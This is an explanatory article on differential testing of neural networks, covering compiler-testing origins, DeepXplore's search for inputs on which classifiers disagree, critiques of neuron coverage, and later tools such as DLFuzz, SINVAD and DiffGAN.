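# Differential testing of neural networks: finding inputs on which independently trained models disagree

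## What is differential testing, and why apply it to neural networks?

Differential testing finds faults in software by running several systems with the same function on the same inputs and examining those on which their outputs differ. When two programs should compute the same thing but give different outputs, at least one is wrong, and the tester learns this without knowing the correct output. Software engineers developed the method largely on compilers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The tester takes two or more networks trained separately for the same task, such as recognising objects in photographs, and searches for inputs that they classify differently.

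### The test oracle problem

A test needs an input and a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether the output is correct. The oracle may be a human label, a specification or another program. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's work in 1978. They describe the shortage of automatic oracles as a bottleneck, because nearly four decades of advances in generating test inputs automatically don't show whether the outputs are correct. Without a specification, a person has to check each output.

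Crashes are easy to recognize as errors because a crash is never the right answer. Errors are harder to catch when a program finishes but prints a wrong number, and hardest when the program was written to find an answer nobody knew. Testing researchers call programs of this last kind "non-testable". Davis and Weyuker proposed testing them with a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program written by another team or in another programming language. The tester compares the outputs of the two versions.

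Neural networks are non-testable programs. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) call testing them a "particularly pernicious instance" of the oracle problem, because the networks' decision logic comes from training data. People train networks to recognize cats largely because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show one.

In practice, the oracle for a network is a set of labels that people have supplied. Developers keep part of their labelled data out of training and count how often the finished network matches the labels. This measures average performance well enough, but it tests very few of the possible inputs. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of possible images of that size has 1,889 digits. Nearly all of them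 are noise that no one could label, but there are still more legible ones than people could ever label. A computer can easily generate millions of darkened or partly covered photographs, but a person then has to look at each one. Some tasks also require expertise. Pei and colleagues point out that even a security professional has trouble judging whether a program file is malicious without running it, and running and monitoring it in isolation is slow.

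### Origins in compiler testing

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL used the method on C compilers. A generator wrote random C programs, several compilers translated each one, and a script ran the compiled programs and compared their output. In usable software, very few tests produce a difference, so people had few to examine, but millions of tests still yield a steady stream of bugs. McKeeman presents this as a trade of computer time for human effort. Another script then shortened each program that had produced a difference, deleting statements and simplifying expressions until 500 or 600 lines were reduced to a few. This often took 10,000 or more compilations, again using computer time to save human effort.

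Many of the bugs were small and odd. One compiler rejected the legal expression `1 == 1 == 1`, and another computed `x != 0 ? x/x : 1` incorrectly. The system found new bugs every day it was used, mostly in the compilers that DIGITAL had brought in for comparison. DIGITAL's engineers built similar harnesses for a C preprocessor, Fortran arrays and a new printing function. McKeeman also suggested comparing an old compiler with its replacement and flagging every changed result, right or wrong. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes this kind of comparison at Google, where engineers run the same input through two versions of the software.

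Two difficulties from this period also arise with neural networks. The first is generating useful inputs. Random characters rarely exercised anything in a compiler beyond its first stage, so the generator had to produce proper C. The second is false alarms. The C standard leaves some decisions to the compiler, so two compilers can differ on a program that depends on one of those decisions and both be correct.

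Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, dealt with both by building a generator, Csmith, that writes only programs with a single meaning. These programs avoid all 191 kinds of behaviour that the 1999 C standard leaves undefined, and their results do not depend on any of the 52 kinds it leaves unspecified. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. The GCC compiler shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux, for example, compiled one comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

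With three or more compilers, Yang and colleagues took the majority output as probably right. They never saw a majority, or even two unrelated compilers, produce the same wrong output, though they acknowledge that they would not notice if every compiler made the same error. They hypothesize that this is because most compiler bugs arise in the stages that transform an internal representation of the program, and unrelated compilers use quite different representations. That explanation is specific to how people build compilers, so it gives no reason to expect that neural networks, which often learn from the same data, will also make different errors.

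Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Agreement between two systems is an unsound oracle because both may give the same wrong answer, and an incomplete one because they may give different answers that are both acceptable. Csmith avoids most of the second problem by construction. The corresponding precaution for image classifiers is to use only valid inputs, which a competent person would recognise as belonging to the task and could label. If two networks disagree about a smudge halfway between a 4 and a 9, the disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

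### Classifiers and decision boundaries

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by passing the numbers that make up the input, such as pixel values, through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples.

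The last layer usually produces one number per class, called the class confidence. Each confidence is between 0 and 1, and the confidences for all the classes add up to 1. The confidence that network *F* gives to class *c* on input *x* is written *F*(*x*)[*c*]. The network's answer is the class with the highest confidence, but it can be wrong even when that confidence is near 1.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. The boundary between "cat" and "dog" consists of the inputs where *F*(*x*)[cat] and *F*(*x*)[dog] are equal and no other class scores higher. If the input is a single number, the boundary is a point, and if the input is two numbers, it is a curve. For a 28-by-28 image, the boundary is a surface in 784-dimensional space, and no one can draw it or determine it by inspecting the weights.

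Two networks trained for the same task will have somewhat different decision boundaries. They may have started training from different random weights, have different architectures (the number, size and arrangement of layers), or have learnt from different data. Any of these differences can lead a pair to be called "independently trained", but they do not make the networks equally independent. Pei and colleagues explain their method with two networks that differ in both data and parameters, but in their experiments the three networks for each task differed mainly in architecture. Their three driving networks, for instance, all learnt from the same set of recordings.

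Differential testing suits neural networks partly because training a second small classifier takes only one more run, whereas writing an independent C compiler takes a skilled team. But if a tester only repeats the training with new random starting weights, both networks share the same data and architecture, and the test may miss any faults these cause.

### Why the boundary has to be searched for

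Ordinary software has boundaries too, and testers have long concentrated on them. Suppose a museum admits children under 12 free. A programmer who types "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" gets every age right except 12, and a test on randomly chosen visitors may well miss the mistake. Boundary value testing therefore tries 11, 12 and 13. The written rule gives the tester both the place to probe and the correct answer there.

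Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, note that testers can also apply boundary value analysis to trained networks, but a network has no written rule to start from. A tester can find points on its boundary by altering an image until the network's answer changes. The change alone doesn't prove the network wrong, because the answer should change somewhere between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog. It is an error only if it happens in the wrong place, and only human judgement can determine the right place.

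With a second network, the tester can compare two decision boundaries. Where the boundaries differ, the space between them is a disagreement region, in which the networks give different answers. Any input in that region is a triggering input. If it is also valid, at least one of the networks has its boundary in the wrong place nearby. The region may be so thin that ordinary test images all miss it, so the tester has to search for it. DeepXplore, for example, starts from an image on which the networks agree and changes it step by step until they disagree.

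### An example with one feature

Suppose a classifier has to decide from a single measurement, the diameter of an apple in centimetres, whether the apple is large enough to sell. The correct answer is "yes" above 5.0. Each model has learnt a threshold of its own and answers "yes" above it. Three such models have thresholds of 4.8, 5.2 and 5.3. All three are right about every apple below 4.8 and every apple above 5.3, which leaves the sizes in between:

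| Diameter | Correct answer | Model with threshold 4.8 | Model with threshold 5.2 | Model with threshold 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 to 5.0 | no | yes (wrong) | no | no |
| 5.0 to 5.2 | yes | yes | no (wrong) | no (wrong) |
| 5.2 to 5.3 | yes | yes | yes | no (wrong) |

The models with thresholds at 4.8 and 5.3 disagree on inputs between those values. Every error that either model makes lies in that range, and at each point in it exactly one of them is wrong. Comparing their outputs does not reveal which one. The model with the lower threshold is wrong at 4.9, for example, while the other is wrong at 5.1. Ahuja and colleagues count this among the method's main problems, so somebody still has to label the inputs that trigger disagreement, though there are far fewer of them than a full test set would require.

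Suppose the tester compares the models with cutoffs of 5.2 and 5.3. They disagree only between those two values. From 5.0 to 5.2, both answer "no" to apples that are large enough, so the comparison doesn't reveal the mistake. This is an identical error, a case in which all the models give the same wrong answer. It covers two thirds of the range where at least one of the two models is wrong.

If apples of all sizes in this range are equally common, the models with boundaries at 4.8 and 5.2 are equally accurate, since each misclassifies a strip 0.2 wide. But the first disagrees with the model at 5.3 over a region 0.5 wide, and the second over a region only 0.1 wide. A tester who preferred pairs that seldom disagree would choose the second pair, even though comparing its models misses most of their mistakes. The pairs differ because the boundaries in the first lie on opposite sides of the true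 one, while those in the second lie on the same side. Experiments are needed to find out how often real networks resemble the second pair, and why. Differential testing can also work better on some tasks than in this example, where two wrong models must agree because there are only two possible answers. With ten digits, two networks can both misread a 7 and still disagree, if one classifies it as a 1 and the other as a 9.

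### Adversarial examples and library testing

Adversarial examples also come from altering an input until a network errs, but differential testing identifies errors differently. An adversarial example is an input changed, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that one particular model misclassifies it. The test oracle is the original label, since a picture that still looks the same should get the same answer. This works only for small changes, and Pei and colleagues observe that larger ones bring back the need for manual checks. Differential testing compares the model's output with a second model's, so it permits visible changes, such as making a road scene much darker, as long as the result remains a valid input. An adversarial example that fools one model and leaves another unaffected is also a triggering input for that pair. Differential testing cannot detect an example that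 fools both models into the same wrong class.

The term "differential testing" is also used for testing deep learning libraries, the software that performs a network's arithmetic. In *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements*, Zou, Zhai and colleagues (2025) generate network models automatically, run each one on three libraries (TensorFlow, PyTorch and MindSpore) with the same input, and measure inconsistency as the largest difference between the outputs. They report 19 new crashes, 16 of which developers confirmed, and 175 cases of inconsistent or undefined numerical results. In these experiments the network is part of the test input, and the suspected fault is in the code that runs it. The comparison does not test whether the network classifies correctly, because three faultless libraries would all reproduce a badly trained network's mistakes.

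## How does DeepXplore search for inputs that split the models?

DeepXplore starts from a seed input on which all the networks agree. At each step it calculates which small change to the input would lower one network's confidence in the shared answer while keeping the other networks' confidence high. This calculation uses the networks' weights and gradients, so DeepXplore is a white-box method. Pei and colleagues combined the search with a measure they called neuron coverage, which estimates how much of a network a set of tests has exercised. Other researchers have since disputed the value of that measure.

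### The objective

To search step by step, the algorithm needs one number that rises as the networks approach a disagreement. This number is the objective. Suppose that networks *A*, *B* and *C* all assign an input *x* to class *c*, and that the algorithm has picked *C* at random as the network to split off from the others. The objective is then:

*A*(*x*)[*c*] + *B*(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ · *C*(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ · *n*(*x*)

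The objective rises when *A* and *B* become more confident in class *c* and when *C* becomes less confident. The tester sets λ₁ (lambda) to decide how much a fall in *C*'s confidence counts. The last term is meant to increase neuron coverage: *n*(*x*) is the output of a neuron that no test has activated so far, and λ₂ sets its weight. With more than three networks, the sum includes every network except the one picked to disagree.

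For example, suppose λ₁ is 1 and there is no coverage term. If the confidences on the seed input are 0.95 for *A*, 0.93 for *B* and 0.90 for *C*, the objective is 0.95 + 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.98. If they fall to 0.80, 0.75 and 0.35 after some steps, the objective rises to 1.20, because *C*'s confidence falls by 0.55, more than the combined fall of 0.33 for *A* and *B*. In a task with two classes, *C* now gives the other class 0.65, so it has changed its answer while *A* and *B* have kept theirs. In a task with ten classes, 0.35 might still be *C*'s highest confidence, and the search would have to continue. The objective lowers *C*'s confidence in the original class without specifying which class should replace it.

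If the objective contained only *C*, the search could succeed by changing the image so much that all three networks moved to the same new class, which would reveal no disagreement. Including *A* and *B* discourages this if λ₁ is not too large. When all three networks have the same confidence *q*, the objective without its coverage term equals (2 − λ₁)*q*. The search avoids lowering *q* when λ₁ is below 2, because that lowers the objective, but above 2 a fall in *q* raises it.

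Pei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.5 to 3 and timed how long the search took to find its first triggering input. On ImageNet photographs, the search was fastest at λ₁ = 2 (1.21 seconds on average) and slowest at 3 (1.72 seconds). On MNIST, it became steadily faster as λ₁ increased, from 0.28 seconds at 0.5 to 0.17 seconds at 3, so the best value depends on the task.

### One pass through the algorithm

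The gradient of the objective is a list of numbers, one for each pixel. Each number tells how fast the objective would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training a network involves a similar calculation, but training holds the input fixed and adjusts the weights, while DeepXplore holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Moving repeatedly in the direction of the gradient is called gradient ascent. The algorithm goes through these steps:

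1. Take the next seed input from the list, returning to the start of the list when it runs out. All the networks should assign the seed to the same class.
2. Pick one network at random.
3. Choose a neuron that no test has activated so far, and compute the objective.
4. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input.
5. Alter the gradient so that the next change obeys a rule the tester has set, such as "only make the image darker or brighter".
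6. Multiply the gradient by a step size, *s*, and add the result to the input.
7. Run the networks on the new input. If the picked network's answer differs from the others', save the input as a test, record which neurons it activated and go to the next seed. Otherwise return to step 3.
8. After a seed is finished, check the neuron coverage of the saved tests, and stop if it has reached the level the tester asked for.

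The seeds need no labels. The search cannot find identical errors, but Pei and colleagues expected these to be rare.

A small step size makes the search slow to reach a boundary, while a large one can make it jump back and forth across the best region. On ImageNet, finding the first input that split the models took 9.3 seconds on average with a step size *s* of 0.01, 1.06 seconds with *s* = 10 and 6.66 seconds with *s* = 100. On the driving networks, the step size made almost no difference.

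The printed algorithm puts no limit on the number of steps for one seed, even though some searches cannot succeed. For example, the apple classifiers with thresholds of 4.8, 5.2 and 5.3 centimetres all accept a 6-centimetre apple. If the algorithm picks the model with the 5.3 threshold, the search can shrink the apple until only that model rejects it. But if it picks the model with the 5.2 threshold, the search cannot succeed, because no diameter makes that model differ from both of the others. The model at 5.3 changes its answer first as the apple shrinks, and the model at 4.8 changes first if the search starts from a small apple and enlarges it. An image can change in far more ways than a single diameter can, so a search on images usually has other changes to try.

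### Constraints on the image

Gradient ascent without any restriction changes each pixel separately, and the result can look like noise. Pei and colleagues therefore alter the gradient before each step. For images they used three rules:

- **Lighting.** Every pixel changes by the same amount. The algorithm averages the gradient over the whole image, then brightens the image if the average is positive and darkens it if the average is negative.
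- **One rectangle.** Only the pixels inside a single small rectangle change, as if something were blocking part of the camera's view. The algorithm may place the rectangle anywhere in the image.
- **Many small patches.** The algorithm chooses a tiny square at each step and may only darken it. After many steps the squares resemble specks of dirt on a lens.

In one example, a driving network correctly steers left on a photograph of a bend, but when the photograph is slightly darker, it steers right into the guardrail.

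The lighting rule lets the search change only an image's overall brightness, even though a 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels that could vary separately. The gradient only determines whether to brighten or darken the image, so a tester could find the same images without it by trying one brightness level after another. Pei and colleagues printed sample images for all three rules but otherwise used only the lighting rule in their experiments on images. Their results on images therefore provide little evidence about how well gradients guide a less restricted search.

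*DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems*, a review on the blog of the verification company Foretellix, includes replies from DeepXplore's authors. The reviewer complained that the rules allow only small changes to existing images, so they would never produce a scene such as driving on the left. The authors agreed that the rules were inflexible but said they had chosen changes that gradients can guide efficiently. Rotating an image or replacing one model of car with another does not fit this method, so a tester would have to try such changes at random. The authors had also started the search from random inputs, and it still found triggering inputs, but these did not look like real images. Even with a real photograph as the seed, the rules do not guarantee a valid input.

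### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests has run. Tests can't find a fault in a line they never run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because the program performs much the same operations on every input. Pei and colleagues reached 100% code coverage on each of their networks with ten randomly chosen inputs.

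They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the network's arithmetic units, and its output is a number that it passes on to later units. The neuron counts as activated if this number exceeds a threshold, *t*. For a set of tests *T* and a network with the set of neurons *N*, neuron coverage is the share of neurons that the tests have activated:

NCov(*T*) = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|

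The formula printed in the paper has the symbol for "for all" where this one has "for at least one". That must be a slip, because Pei and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that a neuron is covered if its output passes the threshold "for at least one input", and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise defines a neuron as covered by a single test case. For example, if one test activates neurons 1 and 2 in a four-neuron network and another activates neurons 2 and 3, together they cover three neurons. Under the printed formula they would cover only neuron 2, and adding a test could never raise the coverage.

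Pei and colleagues expected the measure to work because they believed each neuron tends to detect its own feature. A photograph of a clown, for example, might activate the neurons for "nose" and "red" together, which ordinary test photographs seldom do. To support this, they compared pairs of digit images on LeNet-5, a small network with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 activated neurons on average, and images of two different digits shared 46. This shows that activation depends on what is in the image, but not that activating more neurons uncovers more errors.

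Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold, and no rule determines the right one. At *t* = 0.75, ten random inputs activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons in the networks that Pei and colleagues tested. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured eight networks on unmodified test images and found average coverage of 85.6% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

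### Results on fifteen networks

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets. The networks ranged in size from LeNet-1, with 52 neurons, to ResNet50, with 94,059. For each network, they drew 2,000 seed inputs at random from the test data and counted how many inputs the search found on which the networks disagreed.

| Task | Networks | Triggering inputs found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073, 1,968 and 827 |
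| Photographs (ImageNet) | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969, 1,976 and 1,996 |
| Steering from road images | three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | three networks | 1,103, 789 and 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | three networks | 2,000, 2,000 and 2,000 |

Changing the brightness made the photograph classifiers disagree for at least 98% of the seeds. These networks were good by the standards of the time, with the correct class among their five most confident answers for between 92.6% and 96.4% of unaltered test photographs. The high counts therefore mean that almost every seed could be darkened or brightened until the networks disagreed, not that the networks were usually wrong. The counts do not record how much the brightness had to change.

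The counts also do not measure the networks' quality. LeNet-4 was slightly more accurate than LeNet-1 on ordinary digits (98.59% against 98.33%), yet the search found nearly twice as many triggering inputs for LeNet-4. The apple example suggests a possible reason. When images can vary only in brightness, a network is easy to split off if it changes its answer before the others do, and hard if it changes after some of the others but before the rest, whatever its accuracy.

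Averaged over all the networks, the search found at least one input per second that split the models, on an ordinary laptop. Pei and colleagues note that training VGG-16 on ImageNet could take seven days on a single graphics card, while computing its prediction and gradient for one image took about 120 milliseconds on the same card. The method therefore suits tasks for which several trained networks already exist. A tester who has to train a second large network for the comparison loses most of this speed advantage, and Harel-Canada and colleagues expected differential testing to become less practical as networks required more resources to train.

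### How different the networks have to be

Pei and colleagues tested how much two networks must differ for the search to succeed. They trained LeNet-1 on all 60,000 MNIST training images for 10 epochs (passes through the data), then trained variants that each differed from it in one respect. For each variant, they ran the search from 100 seeds and counted the steps to the first input on which the two networks disagreed, giving up after 1,000.

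| What differs | Size of the difference | Average steps to the first triggering input |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | none within 1,000 steps, then 616, 504, 257 |
| Filters per layer | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 70, 54, 33, 19 |
| Training epochs | 5, 10, 20, 40 | 454, 434, 349, 210 |

A filter is a small set of weights that responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Networks that differed by one filter per layer were much easier to split than networks whose training sets differed by 10,000 images, a sixth of the data. Part of this effect may come from the initial weights, which cannot be identical when one network has an extra filter.

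The experiment used only small networks and one easy task, so the step counts will not carry over to other cases. But the trend matters when choosing networks to compare. The search works best on networks with different architectures, such as those in the main experiments. It is slow when the networks differ only in a small part of their training data, as they might after a developer corrects a few labels and retrains. A failed search on two such networks is weak evidence that they behave alike, because the step limit may have ended it too soon.

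### Retraining and mislabelled data

Pei and colleagues tried two uses for the triggering inputs, one of which was to improve the networks. They added 100 triggering inputs to the training data of each of the three LeNets, labelled them with the answer most of the networks gave, and trained the networks for five more epochs. For comparison, they did the same with 100 randomly selected images and with 100 adversarial examples. The networks given triggering inputs gained 1 to 3 percentage points more accuracy than the others.

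The 1 to 3 points are a margin over the other two ways of adding data, not a gain over the original networks. The three LeNets in the main experiments already scored between 98.33% and 98.96% on the ordinary test set, so none of them could have gained even 2 points there. Pei and colleagues made this comparison only on digits, where the networks are right so often that a majority vote usually gives a good label.

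The other use was to find corrupted training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on the ordinary MNIST images and another on a copy in which they had relabelled 30% of the 9s as 1s. They then searched for inputs that the network trained on clean data classified as 9 and the other classified as 1. They marked the training images most similar to these inputs as suspect, and this identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

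The result shows that inputs on which two networks disagree can be used to find a fault in the training data, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters had a network trained on a clean copy of the same data, and they knew which two digits to examine. In practice, someone with a clean copy could find the altered labels by comparing the two copies directly. The experiment did not include the more useful case, in which the second network is trained on separately collected data. The paper also does not report how many correctly labelled images the procedure marked as suspect, so the 95.6% could have come with many false alarms.

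### Does neuron coverage improve the search?

Pei and colleagues report that their tests activated 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random test images, and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. This shows that the search can activate more neurons, as it is designed to, but not that activating more neurons leads to more errors. To isolate the effect of coverage, they ran the search on MNIST with the coverage term switched off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1). They repeated this comparison for a total of three runs, each with 2,000 randomly chosen seeds and an activation threshold of 0.25.

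| Run | Neuron coverage, off and on | Triggering inputs, off and on | Average distance from the seed, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4%, 70.6% | 871, 776 | 237.9, 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7%, 67.8% | 789, 680 | 194.6, 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9%, 70.2% | 734, 658 | 170.8, 182.7 |

With the coverage term on, coverage rose by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and the search found 10% to 14% fewer triggering inputs. Pei and colleagues accept this loss because a tester can produce any number of triggering inputs by slightly changing an existing one, and they would all have the same cause. They argue that the coverage term makes the tests more diverse, and cite the last column as evidence.

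The distance in that column is the sum of the changes to all the pixels between the seed and the triggering input, so it does not measure how much the triggering inputs differ from one another. Under the lighting rule, every pixel changes by the same amount until it reaches black or white, so a greater distance mostly means that the image was brightened or darkened more. The distances also varied widely from run to run, and the first run without the coverage term changed the images more than the third run with it. These figures do not establish that the coverage term uncovered more kinds of error.

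High coverage can also be too easy to reach. When Pei and colleagues left out one type of layer whose neurons were hard to activate, they reached 100% coverage on the MNIST networks in about 7 seconds from 9 seeds. Once coverage reaches 100%, it cannot distinguish a thorough set of tests from a poor one. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) cite an experiment in which 25 random inputs came close to full neuron coverage, and they observed further corner-case behaviour after coverage had reached 100%. Pei and colleagues had told Foretellix that full coverage does not guarantee finding all bugs. If a network was never trained on some situation, it has no neurons devoted to that situation, so tests can activate every neuron without testing how the network handles it.

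Another possibility is that tests with high coverage find errors for reasons unrelated to coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argued from preliminary experiments that these tests find errors because they search for adversarial inputs. A method that pushes images towards misclassification will find misclassified images, and its coverage may rise as a side effect.

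Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest test of the idea. They took two standard methods of generating adversarial examples and added a term that spreads activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer, which usually raises coverage. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks. They checked whether sets with higher coverage fooled the networks more often. The eight networks, two methods and four activation thresholds gave 64 correlations, of which only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative.

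Most of the correlations were weak, so the study is better evidence that coverage is uninformative than that it is harmful. The abstract makes the stronger claim that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected". The average share of images that fooled the network did fall from 65% to 35% as the weight of the added term increased, but any additional aim would compete with the attack, even one unrelated to neurons. In the body of the paper, Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their finding as a lack of correlation and write that they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

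They also found that raising coverage can concentrate the tests on one kind of error, which a tester could easily miss. They took 300 digits, 30 from each class, that one network classified correctly, and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of them as 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage is to make every digit look more like an 8 to the network. The resulting tests lack the diversity that coverage is supposed to bring.

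These experiments all altered images to fool one network at a time, while DeepXplore looks for disagreements between several. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore also ran DeepXplore's published code on digits and road scenes. Again they found no strong positive correlation between coverage and error detection, image realism or the balance of predicted classes. DeepXplore turned some of the road scenes completely white, which can happen because its lighting rule sets no limit on the change in brightness.

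Harel-Canada and colleagues also question the reasoning behind the measure. Studies that visualise what activates a neuron have found neurons that respond to things as different as cats, foxes and cars, so activating such a neuron does not test one feature. Even if every neuron detected a single feature, a test set would need to include different combinations of features. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, one photograph containing both covers both neurons, but the network may still fail on a stop sign with no vehicle near it. A network with *n* neurons has 2ⁿ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, and maximising coverage favours the one in which all are active.

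*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) summarises a study by Yan and colleagues, who generated tests with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, and trained networks further on them. Raising the coverage measures did not improve the networks' quality correspondingly. DeepHunter was also less effective than a standard adversarial attack guided by gradients alone.

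Researchers have responded mostly by designing finer measures. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, survey 89 papers and identify neuron coverage as the first measure of its kind. Some later measures divide the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into intervals and count how many intervals the tests reach. Others follow sequences of neurons through several layers, or measure how far a test's activations lie from those of the training data. Guo and colleagues link a dip in publications in 2021 to growing scepticism about such measures, and report that work picked up again from 2022 with new approaches. They list the relation between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one of the newer measures, which considers whole layers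 of neurons together.

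## How do later tools find disagreements without access to the models' internals?

DeepXplore needs the networks' weights, a seed input, hand-written rules for changing the image, and at least two networks for the same task. Testers often lack some of these. Many companies offer a model only as an online service that returns answers but hides the weights. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) add in *DiffGAN* that software such as TensorFlow Lite, which runs compressed models, typically gives no access to intermediate values either.

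Later tools omit different parts of this list. DLFuzz uses gradients but not a second network. SINVAD uses neither gradients nor hand-written rules, and DiffGAN also works without seeds. LATTE, published in 2026, starts from seeds but makes a single change to each image instead of searching step by step.

### DLFuzz: one network compared with itself

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DLFuzz* that similar networks are hard to find for many tasks. Their tool changes an image by an amount too small to see and counts an error if the network's answer changes. They call this "differential fuzzing" (fuzzing means testing software with large numbers of mutated inputs). But the tool uses only one model, and the inputs it finds are adversarial examples.

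The search is also still white-box. If the network assigns the original image to class *c*, DLFuzz maximises this objective by gradient ascent:

(sum of the confidences in the *k* next most likely classes) − (confidence in *c*) + λ · (sum of the outputs of selected neurons)

The default value of *k* is 4. The last term is meant to raise neuron coverage, as in DeepXplore.

On six of DeepXplore's networks, with 20 images for each, DLFuzz produced on average 4.4 times as many inputs that changed a network's answer as DeepXplore did, and its changes to the images were about 90% smaller. Guo, Jiang and colleagues looked at all 366 of these inputs and found none in which the change had altered what the image showed. However, the ratio of 4.4 overstates DLFuzz's advantage, because DLFuzz can keep several inputs from the same image, while DeepXplore moves on after each success. On LeNet-1 and LeNet-4,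 DeepXplore found 20 inputs from the 20 images, which is the most it can find in one pass.

Dropping the second network also means missing some errors. If a network misclassifies a 7 as a 1 both before and after DLFuzz changes the image, DLFuzz detects no difference, whereas a second network might have classified the 7 correctly and so disagreed with the first.

### SINVAD: searching a latent space

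A tester without gradients can search for disagreements using a generative model, which is a network trained to produce images resembling its training images. This gives a smaller space to search than the pixels themselves. Altering pixels at random and keeping the changes that bring two networks closer to disagreement soon produces noise that nobody could label.

SINVAD uses a generative model called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, the latent vector, and its decoder turns a latent vector back into an image. The latent space is the set of all possible latent vectors. After training, most points near the vector of a real digit decode to something that looks like a digit. Averaging the pixels of two digits superimposes them, but averaging their latent vectors tends to give a single shape somewhere between them.

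*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) ran the same search on raw pixels and on latent vectors. The two images scored equally well, but the one from the pixel search looked like static and the one from the latent search looked like a digit. The latent vectors for MNIST had 400 numbers, about half as many as the 784 pixels, so the improvement in realism came mainly from the kinds of images the decoder can produce and much less from searching over fewer values.

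Tools can also avoid searching pixels without using a learned latent space. According to *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), DeepJanus converts an image into a series of control points, moves them slightly and redraws the image. This requires someone to build a suitable model of the input for each kind of data.

SINVAD uses a genetic algorithm to search a population of candidate vectors. It starts by encoding a seed image as a vector and adding random noise. The algorithm gives each candidate a fitness score, then combines and randomly alters the better ones to make the next generation. It needs only the scores, so the networks can remain black boxes.

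For differential testing, Kang and colleagues defined a fitness function in which lower is better. Let *N* and *N′* be the two networks, *i*₀ the seed image and *c* the class that *N′* assigns to it. A new image *i* then has the fitness:

- infinity, if *N* assigns *i* to class *c*
- (2 + *N*(*i*)[*c*] − *N′*(*i*)[*c*]) · *d*(*i*, *i*₀), otherwise

Here *d* is the distance between the latent vectors of the two images. The bracket is smallest when *N*'s confidence in *c* has fallen and that of *N′* has stayed high. It equals 1.2 if the confidences are 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, and 2 if both are 0.1.

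This function has two weaknesses. All the images that *N* still assigns to *c* score infinity, so the algorithm can't rank them by how close they are to a disagreement. The function as printed also doesn't use *N′*'s answer for the new image. Both networks could assign that image to the same new class, and in the example above it would score better than the image on which they disagree if it were less than 60% as far from the seed.

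Kang and colleagues used the method to compare their own nine-layer network with the larger VGG-19 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They showed a few images on which the networks disagreed but gave no counts. They suggest that if many such images had grey backgrounds, a tester could infer that one network performs poorly on grey backgrounds, but they call the results "far from conclusive".

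Staying close to the seed also leads the search towards borderline images. In a related experiment with one network, SINVAD produced a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. It looks like handwriting but isn't a valid input.

### DiffGAN: images without seeds

DiffGAN starts from random latent vectors, so it isn't limited to variations on existing images. It generates images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent vector into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic images for the discriminator to classify them as real.

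Aghababaeyan and colleagues assumed that a tester has no access to the classifiers' training data, so they trained their GAN on the classifiers' test images and on copies they had rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred or changed in brightness. The same GAN can be used for every pair of classifiers that handle the same kind of image.

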